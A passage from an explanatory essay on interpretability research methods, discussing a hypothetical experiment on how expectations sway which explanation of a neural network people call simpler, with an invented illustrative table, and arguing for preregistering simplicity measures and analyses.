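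Since the groups differed only in what they had read, this result would be good evidence that expectations can change which explanation people call simpler. If the true effect is 40 percentage points, at least four in ten people would have answered differently if they had read the other text.

The result would not show which explanation is true, or that the other people's answers depended on expectations. Some participants might have guessed the experiment's purpose and tried to help, and others might have said "simpler" when they meant "more likely". The result would also apply only to people's informal sense of simplicity. To test a formal measure, the psychologist could ask participants to choose a code before anyone calculates description lengths, and see whether those who expected memorising choose codes that suit tables.

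Even if 11 people in each group chose A, expectations could still matter. The reading might have been too weak to change anyone's mind, or both groups might share a stronger belief from their training. With 20 people in each group, the experiment would also usually miss a true effect of 20 percentage points. Detecting one reliably would take about a hundred people per group.

A larger version could also vary the network. The psychologist could build one network that uses tables and another that counts, let participants run their own experiments, and ask them which explanation they would report. The table below shows an invented result, with 20 people in each cell.

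| Chose the table explanation | Expected memorising | Expected counting |
|---|---|---|
| Network built with tables | 18 | 12 |
| Network built to count | 8 | 2 |

With both expectation groups combined, 30 of 40 people chose tables when the network used tables, and 10 of 40 chose them when the network counted, a difference of 50 percentage points. With both networks combined, 26 of 40 people chose tables when they expected memorising, and 14 of 40 chose them when they expected counting, a difference of 30 percentage points. In this example, the network influenced people's conclusions more than their expectations did, but their expectations still had a large effect.

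Researchers could run the same experiment cheaply on the language models that now write most feature labels by changing what the prompt says about the network. This would measure the models' bias, which may differ from people's.

### Fixing the measure in advance

Psychologists responded to a wave of false positives partly by preregistering their studies, which means publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that interpretability researchers preregister their analyses too. It divides an interpretability task into three choices: which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation to allow, and how to measure error. The paper argues that once researchers have made these choices, finding the best explanation is an objective problem, although several explanations may tie.

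A preregistered plan could specify the random networks, the score, the result that would count as a failure, and predictions about interventions. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what operation a component performs, then work out which later quantities should change when they disturb it and which should not. Registering those predictions would show that nobody had adjusted them to fit the results. It would also stop researchers from trying thousands of defensible settings, like those in *Explanation Multiplicity*, and reporting the one they liked.

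Simplicity is harder to preregister than an experiment. Ruth can't know how an ablation will turn out until she runs it, but she can calculate how simple an explanation is as soon as she has written it down. If she registers the number of parts as her measure after she and Paul have described their explanations, she already knows that hers will count as simpler, because it has three parts and his has nine. Similarly, someone who had seen both XOR algorithms could register whichever set of gates favoured the one they preferred.

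Registration prevents this only if Ruth and Paul choose the measure before they have their explanations. If it is too late for that, they could ask someone who hasn't seen either explanation to choose the measure, or agree on one and apply it to networks that neither of them has studied. The measure could still suit somebody's expectations. To make this visible, Ruth and Paul could each nominate a measure, agree beforehand on what to conclude if the results disagree, and report both results.

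*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests a more open approach, in which researchers state a prior over explanations and update it by Bayes' rule. The prior can favour sparse or modular explanations, and readers who disagree with it can recalculate with their own. Ruth and Paul's data favour neither explanation, so updating would leave their registered prior unchanged.
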